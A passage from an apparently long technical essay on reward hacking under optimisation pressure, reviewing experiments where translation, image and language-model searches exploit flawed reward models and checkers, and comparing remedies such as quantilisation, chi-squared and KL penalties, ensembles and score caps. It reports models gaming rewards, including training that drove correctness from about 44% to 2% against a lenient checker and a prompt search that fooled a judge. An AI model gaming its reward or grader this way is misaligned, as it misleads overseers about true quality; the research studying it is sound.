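| Genetic search, system's words and dictionary | 0.555 | 0.032 |
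| Genetic search, full word list | 0.551 | −0.326 |
| Reranking by the mixed objective | 0.362 | 0.369 |
| Genetic search by the mixed objective, system's words | 0.420 | 0.395 |

Reranking slightly improved the held-out score, but genetic search with the same objective lowered it sharply. In a related test with the full word list, the COMET score rose for 148 of the 150 sentences, and the UniTE score fell for 142 of those. One correct translation, about a model killed by a chef, became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". Jon and Bojar found that reference-free COMET gave higher scores to translations with unusual words and extra names and adjectives.

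Comparing reranking with genetic search doesn't answer Garrabrant's question, because the genetic search reached much higher COMET scores. It also considered up to 600,000 candidates per sentence, while reranking considered 40. Best-of-n with 600,000 draws might have damaged the translations too.

The two genetic searches guided by reference-free COMET make a better comparison because their COMET scores were almost equal, at 0.555 and 0.551. The search that could use any English word scored much lower on UniTE and lower on the other neural metrics, but higher on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference (16.7, against 13.2). Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that the moves available to a search can affect translation quality even when the final score is nearly the same.

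A search doesn't always have to stay within what the generator would produce to be safe. With the mixed objective, about 70% of the final translations were ones the system had not produced, yet the average UniTE score was higher than with reranking by the same objective. The search probably didn't stray far, because the new translations used only words from the system's own output and two parts of the objective rewarded similarity to that output. The improvement was also uneven, with UniTE rising for 43% of sentences and falling for 35%.

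### Searching image noise

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* compared random search and local search using the same image generator, and its two main experiments seem to give conflicting results about which is better.

In the first experiment, the researchers generated images of object categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The verifier was an image classifier, which scored each image by its confidence that the image showed the right object. The researchers compared best-of-n over random noises with two local methods, zero-order search and search over paths. Zero-order search moves repeatedly to the best of a few neighbouring noises. Search over paths removes some of the noise, adds a little back in several different ways, and continues from the best results.

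As random search scored more noises, the individual images became more convincing but less varied. Local search kept more variety, which the researchers attribute to each search staying near its random starting point. Random search can pick from the whole space every time, so the images it selects cluster around the kinds the verifier scores highest. When the researchers let zero-order search take larger steps, it lost variety too.

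The second experiment used DrawBench, a set of 200 varied text prompts, with a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev. Each method had enough computation to generate about 96 images per prompt. The verifiers were a predictor of visual appeal, CLIPScore (which measures how well an image matches its text), a learned preference model, ImageReward, and an ensemble that averaged the three rankings. A separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the winning images out of 100 on five qualities, including accuracy and originality. Without search, the average grade was 84.29.

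| Verifier | Grade, random search | Grade, zero-order search | Grade, search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Random search got the best grade with every verifier. This doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because the grader judged one image per prompt and so couldn't measure variety across images. A thousand excellent pictures of the same husky would each get a high grade, even though the set has little variety.

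Random search also reached the highest verifier scores, so its better grades may reflect a more successful search. With ImageReward, it raised the verifier's score from 0.97 to 1.58, while zero-order search raised it to 1.50. Dividing the gain in grade by the gain in score gives 4.6 grade points per ImageReward point for random search and 3.6 for zero-order search. Random search has a similar advantage with CLIPScore but none with the visual-appeal predictor. These ratios are weak evidence that local search improved quality less for the same rise in score, but they assume that the grade rises in proportion to the score. The differences in grade are also less than one point on average, and the grader is a model that may make mistakes.

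Following the verifier's gradient is a more aggressive form of local search. The researchers tried this on ImageNet, rescaling the noise after every step to the typical length of random noise. With roughly equal computation, gradient search had no clear advantage over zero-order search.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, found that Direct Noise Optimization, an existing gradient method, clearly exploited its reward. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and a reward for visual appeal, the method produced a high-scoring image that didn't show a fly. When the reward was darkness, it produced almost entirely black images and left out the white cat described in the prompt. The method already penalised unlikely noise, but Zhai and colleagues proved that two noises close together can still lead to very different distributions of images. They also argue that best-of-n is harder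 to exploit, but their main experiments compare noise-optimisation methods only with one another.

Keeping the noise at a normal length doesn't preserve variety either. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) presents a method that keeps the noise at this length, and found that stronger guidance by the reward raised the average score but reduced variety for every method it tested.

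### Is staying within the generator's range enough?

An unchanged generator made all the images in the noise searches, including the ones without a fly. Limiting a search to what the generator can produce therefore does not protect against exploitation. The same is true of text, since, as Wahi points out, a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every finite text. A useful limit has to depend on how probable the outputs are, as the bound np does.

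Small moves don't guarantee small changes in probability. Zhai and colleagues make this point about noise in their proof, and Wahi makes it about prompts, where one extra line of instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one of Wahi's examples, an automatic search altered the prompt of a system that explains its decisions to a judge. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

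Even a search that favours probable outputs can fail if the exploit is already common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. It used GRPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
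| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of accepted ones | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Training sampled only 320 answers, and the same changes occurred in all five repetitions. A second starting model gave similar results, and its correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

Every accepted answer gets the same score, so these figures allow the comparison that Garrabrant proposed. About 44% of accepted answers were correct before training, and about 2% were afterwards. Drawing more answers from the original model and returning any accepted one would keep correctness near 44% if the prompts were similar. Training moved the model towards incorrect accepted answers, even though they scored no higher than correct ones.

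One possible reason is that policy gradient, in a simplified language model, pushes up each answer with above-average reward in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two equally rewarded answers grows faster. Here, wrong accepted answers were more common than correct ones from the start. A shortcut that works on many prompts would also be reinforced on all of them, whereas each correct answer may help with only one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

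### Evolution strategies and policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods vary a model's answers and make the better ones more likely. An evolution strategy varies the weights instead. It makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise εᵢ to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights θ towards the better copies:

new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α sets the size of the step and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy i scored above or below the average.

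An evolution strategy optimises the average score in a small neighbourhood of the weights, not the score at a single point. Suppose one setting scores 100, but only 0.1% of its slightly altered copies keep that score and the rest score 0. Its neighbourhood average is 0.1, lower than that of a setting whose copies all score 1. The strategy should therefore tend to pass over narrow spikes in weight space, which addresses the first prediction in the reply to Garrabrant.

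Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter language model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so three meaningless symbols would score as well as "Red" for the prompt "Name one primary color". They ran each setting four times, using 30 copies of the model per step for the evolution strategy and a range of KL penalties for GRPO.

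| Method | KL penalty β | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

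With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The table's averages exclude these runs, so they understate how badly those settings could fail. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards with no penalty and produced no nonsense. A strong enough penalty also prevented the nonsense in GRPO, but finding the right strength took a search.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the evolution strategy might exploit the reward less than GRPO. First, a hacked model rarely has good models all around it in weight space, so averaging over neighbours works against it. Second, the methods explore differently. GRPO picks each token at random, so it can happen to produce a single symbol that earns a high reward. In the evolution strategy, each altered copy always chooses its most probable token, so all the variation comes from the weights. They say their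 broader account of why the methods differ still needs direct evidence.

The table contains only eight runs of the evolution strategy. Even if it hacked the reward in one run out of five on average, there would be a 17% chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs. The task also has an unusually simple exploit, and the reward was a formula, so we can learn little from the experiment about the errors of a network trained on human comparisons.

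Later work casts doubt on whether evolution strategies generally keep a model closer to its starting behaviour. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies drifted several orders of magnitude further than models trained with GRPO. During training, the KL divergence of the evolution strategies models kept rising while their performance on an earlier task fell. GRPO had a KL penalty in that comparison, which may explain part of the difference. However, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites research suggesting that GRPO preserves old skills mainly because it learns from the model's own answers.

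*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the evidence of forgetting comes from one model, a small training set, one training task and one test of earlier skills. The model may have overfitted the small training set. The paper adds that neither the distance moved in weight space nor the KL divergence is an established predictor of forgetting. Forgetting differs from reward hacking because a model can lose an old skill without exploiting any error in its new reward. But both can lower true value while the score rises, so a low rate of nonsense answers doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact.

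No one seems to have compared evolution strategies with policy gradients on reward hacking against a learned reward model. The averaging argument gives some reason to expect evolution strategies to find fewer exploits that depend on a precise setting of the weights, but it doesn't apply to exploits that survive small changes to the weights. If a reward model overrates long or flattering answers, most slightly altered copies of a long-winded, flattering model will still score highly, so an evolution strategy will also move towards such answers.

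## Which changes to the search or the reward model help?

Developers can reduce proxy failure by limiting how strongly the search favours high scores, or by changing the scores. They can limit the search without knowing where the reward model is wrong, but this also holds the search back where the reward model is right. Changing the scores can be more selective, but the new scores have their own errors, which a search may find.

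### Three ways to limit selection

The most common limit is the KL penalty, which subtracts β·D from the average score. The exact optimum of this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(U/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

In the row of twelve candidates, no value of β raises the average true value above the 1.92 obtained without selection. The average falls to 1.74 with β = 8, 1.23 with β = 4 and −0.60 with β = 2, whereas best-of-2 raises it to 2.28. The KL penalty does worse because exp(U/β) depends on the size of the scores, and candidate 10 scores 3 points more than any other. If each score is replaced with its rank, a mild penalty raises the average slightly, to about 2.07 at best.

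A KL penalty also preserves faults in the starting distribution. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, imagine a language model that answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. If the user values the neutral answer at 2 and the slanted one at 1, optimising with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%.

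Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/T). A very low temperature T gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random draw. If the draws are candidates 4, 8 and 10 and T = 2, the method returns candidate 10 77% of the time, candidate 4 17% of the time and candidate 8 6% of the time. As n grows, the distribution of its outputs approaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = T.

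Quantilisation draws at random from the top fraction q of the start distribution, ranked by U. In practice, a developer can draw many candidates, keep the highest-scoring fraction q and return one of those at random. An output with starting probability p(x) then has probability p(x)/q if it is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise. For any cost that is never negative,

average cost after selection = (1/q) × Σ p(x) × cost(x) ≤ (average cost before selection)/q,

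where the sum runs over the top fraction only. If one output in a million is harmful, drawing from the top 1% returns a harmful output at most once in 10,000 searches, even if the reward model gives harmful outputs its highest scores. The same limit applies to rare good outputs. A correct proof that the language model writes once in a million attempts would also appear at most once in 10,000 searches.

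Best-of-n can multiply expected harm by at most n, for the same reason that its exposure bound is np. Quantilisation, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of outputs, achieves higher scores for the same worst-case limit. When that limit is tenfold, best-of-10 returns an output at the 91st percentile on average, while a draw from the top tenth averages the 95th.

The table compares three rules on the row, each set to reach nearly the same average score.

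| Selection rule | Average U | Average V | Chance of candidate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2.2 | 6.66 | −0.23 | 52% |
| Best-of-6 | 6.66 | 1.29 | 41% |
| Quantilisation, q = 1/4 | 6.67 | 2.33 | 33% |

Quantilisation does best because it is equally likely to choose candidates 4, 5 and 10, however much higher candidate 10 scores. But if q were 1/12, it would return candidate 10 every time.

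### Finding where more selection starts to hurt

Someone must choose a setting for each of the three rules. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the best setting the hacking threshold if stronger selection beyond it raises the score but lowers the true value. The paper lists four possible patterns for true value as selection becomes stronger: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising then falling, and falling then rising. In the row, true value rises and then falls with best-of-n, but falls throughout with the KL penalty.

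Their theorem is too broad. According to it, these are the only patterns for best-of-n and similar methods whenever the true values are bounded and not negative. But suppose V is 1 for outputs that score in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average true value under best-of-n falls from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25 and is back at 0.37 by n = 100. It can change direction at most once if the average V at each percentile of U changes direction at most once as the percentile rises, which may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

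To locate the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues convert each score to a percentile u, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. With the density nuⁿ⁻¹ derived earlier for best-of-n, the slope of the average true value with respect to n is zero when

∫ V(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. In the row, the solution is about 2.2, which rounds to the correct answer of 2. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that V and u have zero covariance among the outputs that the method returns.

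HedgeTune needs a set of outputs for which the developer knows both U and V. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining V once, from an expensive judge or a larger reward model. Any errors in those values of V then carry over into the search.

The labels also have to cover the highest scores. For large n, best-of-n returns an output from the top 1/n of the start distribution about 63% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs contains about ten from the top 1% but only about one from the top 0.1%. Such a sample can therefore help someone choose between 10 and 100 draws, but it gives little evidence about 1,000 draws.

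In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score equal to the true value except among the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant a lower true value. From about 50 draws upwards, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true value under best-of-n rose and then fell with more draws, well-tuned soft best-of-n kept it at its peak. For reward models whose scores were always at odds with the true value, ignoring the score worked best.

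### Coverage and pessimism

Choosing n well may not be enough, because n controls both how many good outputs the search sees and how many errors it can exploit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what this costs. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between U and V over the start distribution. They compare each method with some better way of answering, and measure how well the start distribution covers those better answers by

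C = the average, over the better answers, of (their probability in the better method)/(their starting probability).

If the better method always gives one particular answer, which the start distribution produces one time in 16, then C = 16.

With U and V between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better method by at most

C/n + √(nε²).

The first term falls as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, which can raise the average squared error from ε² to at most nε². The average error is never more than the square root of the average squared error, so it is at most √n·ε.

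With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 137 draws, where each is about 0.12. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(Cε²), which is 0.04 here. They also prove that in some cases best-of-n cannot get close to that limit for any n. Best-of-n can get close if no single answer is much more likely under the better method than under the start distribution.

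Their own method reaches the limit, up to a constant, by replacing the KL divergence with a different penalty, (C − 1)/2, where C now compares the selected outputs with the start distribution. This is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The optimum multiplies each starting probability by

(U − c)/β if U is above c, and 0 otherwise,

with the cutoff c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An output's weight therefore grows in proportion to its lead over the cutoff, not exponentially with its score.

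The two penalties differ greatly for rare outputs. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the change made an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ vastly more likely, which gives a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 50 million. Limiting C also limits the damage directly, because the average error among selected outputs is at most √(Cε²).

To apply the rule, the algorithm draws n candidates to estimate the cutoff, then draws again and accepts each new candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. If β stays fixed, drawing more candidates brings the results closer to the intended distribution, so the guarantee does not get worse. On the GSM8K maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, but the new method's accuracy did not fall.

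Huang and colleagues call their approach pessimism because it discounts high scores where there is little evidence that the reward model is accurate. The best β depends on ε and C, which a developer doesn't know. The row also shows that the penalty doesn't remove errors. With β = 1.25, the method has an average score of 6.65 and an average true value of 1.10, which is better than the KL penalty but slightly worse than best-of-6.

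### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The χ² penalty treats a rare answer the same way whether it is an exploit or an unusually good solution. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. They say that Huang and colleagues' method prevents accuracy from falling but struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most of the models tested. But Huang and colleagues report several cases in which their method reached a higher peak.

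The alternative, called caution, penalises individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model:

1. Take the reward model's internal features for an answer, meaning the numbers that one of its layers computes.
2. Train a smaller network to predict those features, using ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new candidate, calculate the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
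4. Return the candidate with the highest value of U − w × distance, where w sets the strength of the penalty.

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it learned from and inaccurate on strange ones. It needs no human labels.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy.

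| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

At 512 draws on GSM8K, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model. The advantage falls to 3.3 points when each method uses its best number of draws, n. Yu and colleagues describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but in this table it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

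On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it. The reward model's scores therefore made the selection worse, and the best available method was to choose the most typical answer. This is a useful safeguard, but it can't find an answer better than those the language model already tends to give.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates was a long, incorrect solution that ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and Yu and colleagues say it probably looked unfamiliar because the format was missing. A wrong answer in the correct format might have escaped the penalty.

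When the predictor had to match a random network's features instead of the reward model's, no penalty strength beat the best result without a penalty. Halving the predictor's error lowered accuracy at 512 draws from 82.2% to 80.2%, because the predictor had also learned to predict the features of strange answers.

Caution, which penalises unfamiliar answers, does not protect against exploits that are already common. If a language model often writes long, flattering answers and the reward model overrates them, those answers receive almost no penalty because they are familiar.

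### Do several reward models share their errors?

An older remedy is to train several reward models and hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models. The last two methods penalise an output that only some of the models score highly.

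In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, using the lowest score in an ensemble or penalising variance across its scores prevented the gold score from falling. Simply averaging the scores did not prevent a fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with single reward models.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. If a second reward model gave candidate 10 a score of −4, taking the lower of the two scores for each candidate would return candidate 4. But if the second model gave candidate 10 a score of 9 too, the ensemble would return candidate 10 without any sign of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from separately pretrained language models made a better ensemble than those that differed only in their final training, but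 every member still gave high scores to some kinds of reward hacking.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In their test with four learned judges, this effective number was only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

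A larger search can cancel a gain of this size. For errors with normal or lighter tails and variance v, the average overscoring of the best of n candidates is at most √(2v ln n). Dividing v by 1.5 lowers this limit by 18%, but increasing n from 100 to 1,000 raises it back to its original value.

The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab had no direct access to true quality and measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that random errors in that judge are indistinguishable from errors shared by all the others.

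They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reward model overrates flattery by 2 points, their scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where people value flattery 2 points more. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a proof checker.

A separate test used every possible combination of five judges to choose among up to 32 answers to each maths problem. The selected answers were correct 2.8 percentage points more often with all five judges than with one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No way of combining the scores was reliably better than a plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to choose from.

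### Putting a ceiling on the score

Capping the score makes a KL penalty much safer. If every score lies between 0 and B, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective makes any output at most exp(B/β) times as likely as it was at the start. With B/β = 3, a harmful output can become at most about 20 times as likely, however much too high its original score was. The KL divergence from the starting policy is also at most B/β.

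Capping scores at B discards information, because all outputs above the limit get the same score. In one test by Wang and colleagues, guiding a language model with capped scores gave an average reward of 2.96, compared with 3.10 for the original scores and 2.95 with no guidance.

They therefore looked for the best scores to use within the limits. Their answer is to give B to every output whose original score is above a threshold m and 0 to every output below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average original score that the resulting selection achieves. In practice, they replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve,

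new score = B × σ(a × (U − m)),

where a sets the steepness, and estimate m from ten sampled answers. In the test just mentioned, this raised the average reward to 3.37.

The proof assumes that U is what the user really wants, so the method pursues U as effectively as the ceiling allows. In the row, using the sharp threshold with B/β = 1 raises the average true value from 1.92 to 2.04. With B/β = 3, only candidate 10 is above the threshold, and the average falls to −1.72. The protection comes from the ceiling, and the threshold can make a bad output more likely to be selected.

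Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare answers. On average, it rated their method's answers as better than or equal to the unmodified method's in 67% of cases. This figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than a 67% win rate. If 34% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67%.

### Labelling what the search finds

Developers can correct the reward model's errors that the search exploits, rather than guard against them. They run the search, ask people to compare its results with ordinary outputs, add these comparisons to the training data and retrain the reward model. They repeat this until people agree that the new high-scoring outputs are good.

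This puts labels where they matter most. An error on a very rare answer barely affects the training loss until the search finds that answer and a person marks it as worse. In the row, a comparison between candidates 4 and 10 would add 3.05 to the sum in the training loss, because the reward model scores the worse candidate 3 points higher. If retraining lowered candidate 10's score below 6, the next search would return candidate 4. Which answers get new labels matters more than how many do, because the data-dependent ceiling on gains rises only slowly with M.

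Each round of retraining may correct only the style of answer that people have just labelled, in which case the earlier example with 1,000 harmful styles could take 1,000 rounds. It would take fewer if correcting one style also lowered the reward model's scores for similar ones. Retraining can also introduce new errors, so earlier exploits need checking again.

The rule of three can help decide when to stop. If people check the results of 100 independent searches on new prompts and approve all 100, the rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such searches return a bad result. The reward model must not have trained on the outputs being checked. The conclusion applies only to the same search with the same budget, and it depends on labellers noticing what is wrong.

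### When a learned filter comes first

Some systems use a learned filter to reject unsafe outputs before the reward model chooses among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that drawing more candidates can make such a system more likely to return an unsafe output. This happens when the reward model tends to give very high scores to the few unsafe outputs that the filter wrongly accepts.

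If the highest-scoring outputs that the filter accepts are unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe output tends to 1 as n grows, even if the filter's average error rate is very low.

In an experiment with a language model, the share of returned outputs that passed the filter but failed a separate safety check rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When a different reward model chose among the same candidates, the share instead fell to 6.8%. The choice of reward model therefore determined whether more searching returned more or fewer of the filter's mistakes. The separate check was also a learned classifier, so these rates include its errors.

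Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of the χ² penalty. If a share r of the accepted outputs is unsafe, the share among selected outputs is at most

r + √((C − 1) × r × (1 − r)),

where C compares the selected outputs with all the accepted ones. This limit doesn't grow with n, but it can be much higher than r. With r = 1% and C = 2, it is about 11%. The penalty can also hold back a reward model that would have favoured safe outputs. With the second reward model, the share of unsafe results was 8.7% with the penalty and 6.8% without it.

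### Which remedies survive a stronger search?

Quantilisation, the χ² penalty, and a KL penalty with a capped score keep their guarantees as the number of draws grows, provided that q, β and B stay fixed. Each method sets a target distribution of outputs, and extra draws only help the search match it. Without a cap on the score, a KL penalty or soft best-of-n has no such guarantee if errors are heavy-tailed, because one very large score can outweigh all the others.

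These guarantees are all relative to the start distribution, so they change when a developer replaces random draws with climbs. In the earlier example, one draw in a billion is bad but 1% of climbs end badly. Quantilisation over the top tenth of random draws would return a bad output at most once in 100 million searches. Over the top tenth of climb results, it could do so as often as once in ten searches. The developer would have to measure how often climbs end badly and choose q accordingly.

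Choosing the best n works only while the search stays weak. If true value peaks at 100 draws, a developer who later uses 10,000 loses the benefit. The same can happen at a fixed n if the language model starts to produce high-scoring exploits more often, so developers need to measure the best n again after every change to the model.

Caution, ensembles and filters help against a stronger search only if it can't find bad outputs that also get a high modified score. For ensembles, the search method seems to matter. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance prevented a decline in the gold score under best-of-n, but only reduced the decline under reinforcement learning. Preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold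 score. The results for caution come only from random sampling with up to 512 draws, so they don't show whether a climb could raise the penalised score by making a bad answer look familiar.

Relabelling can make the reward model more reliable under a strong search, but only for the kinds of output that people have seen. People's approval of the results from 1,000 draws is weak evidence of what a million draws or a new local search would find, so each increase in search strength requires another round of labels.
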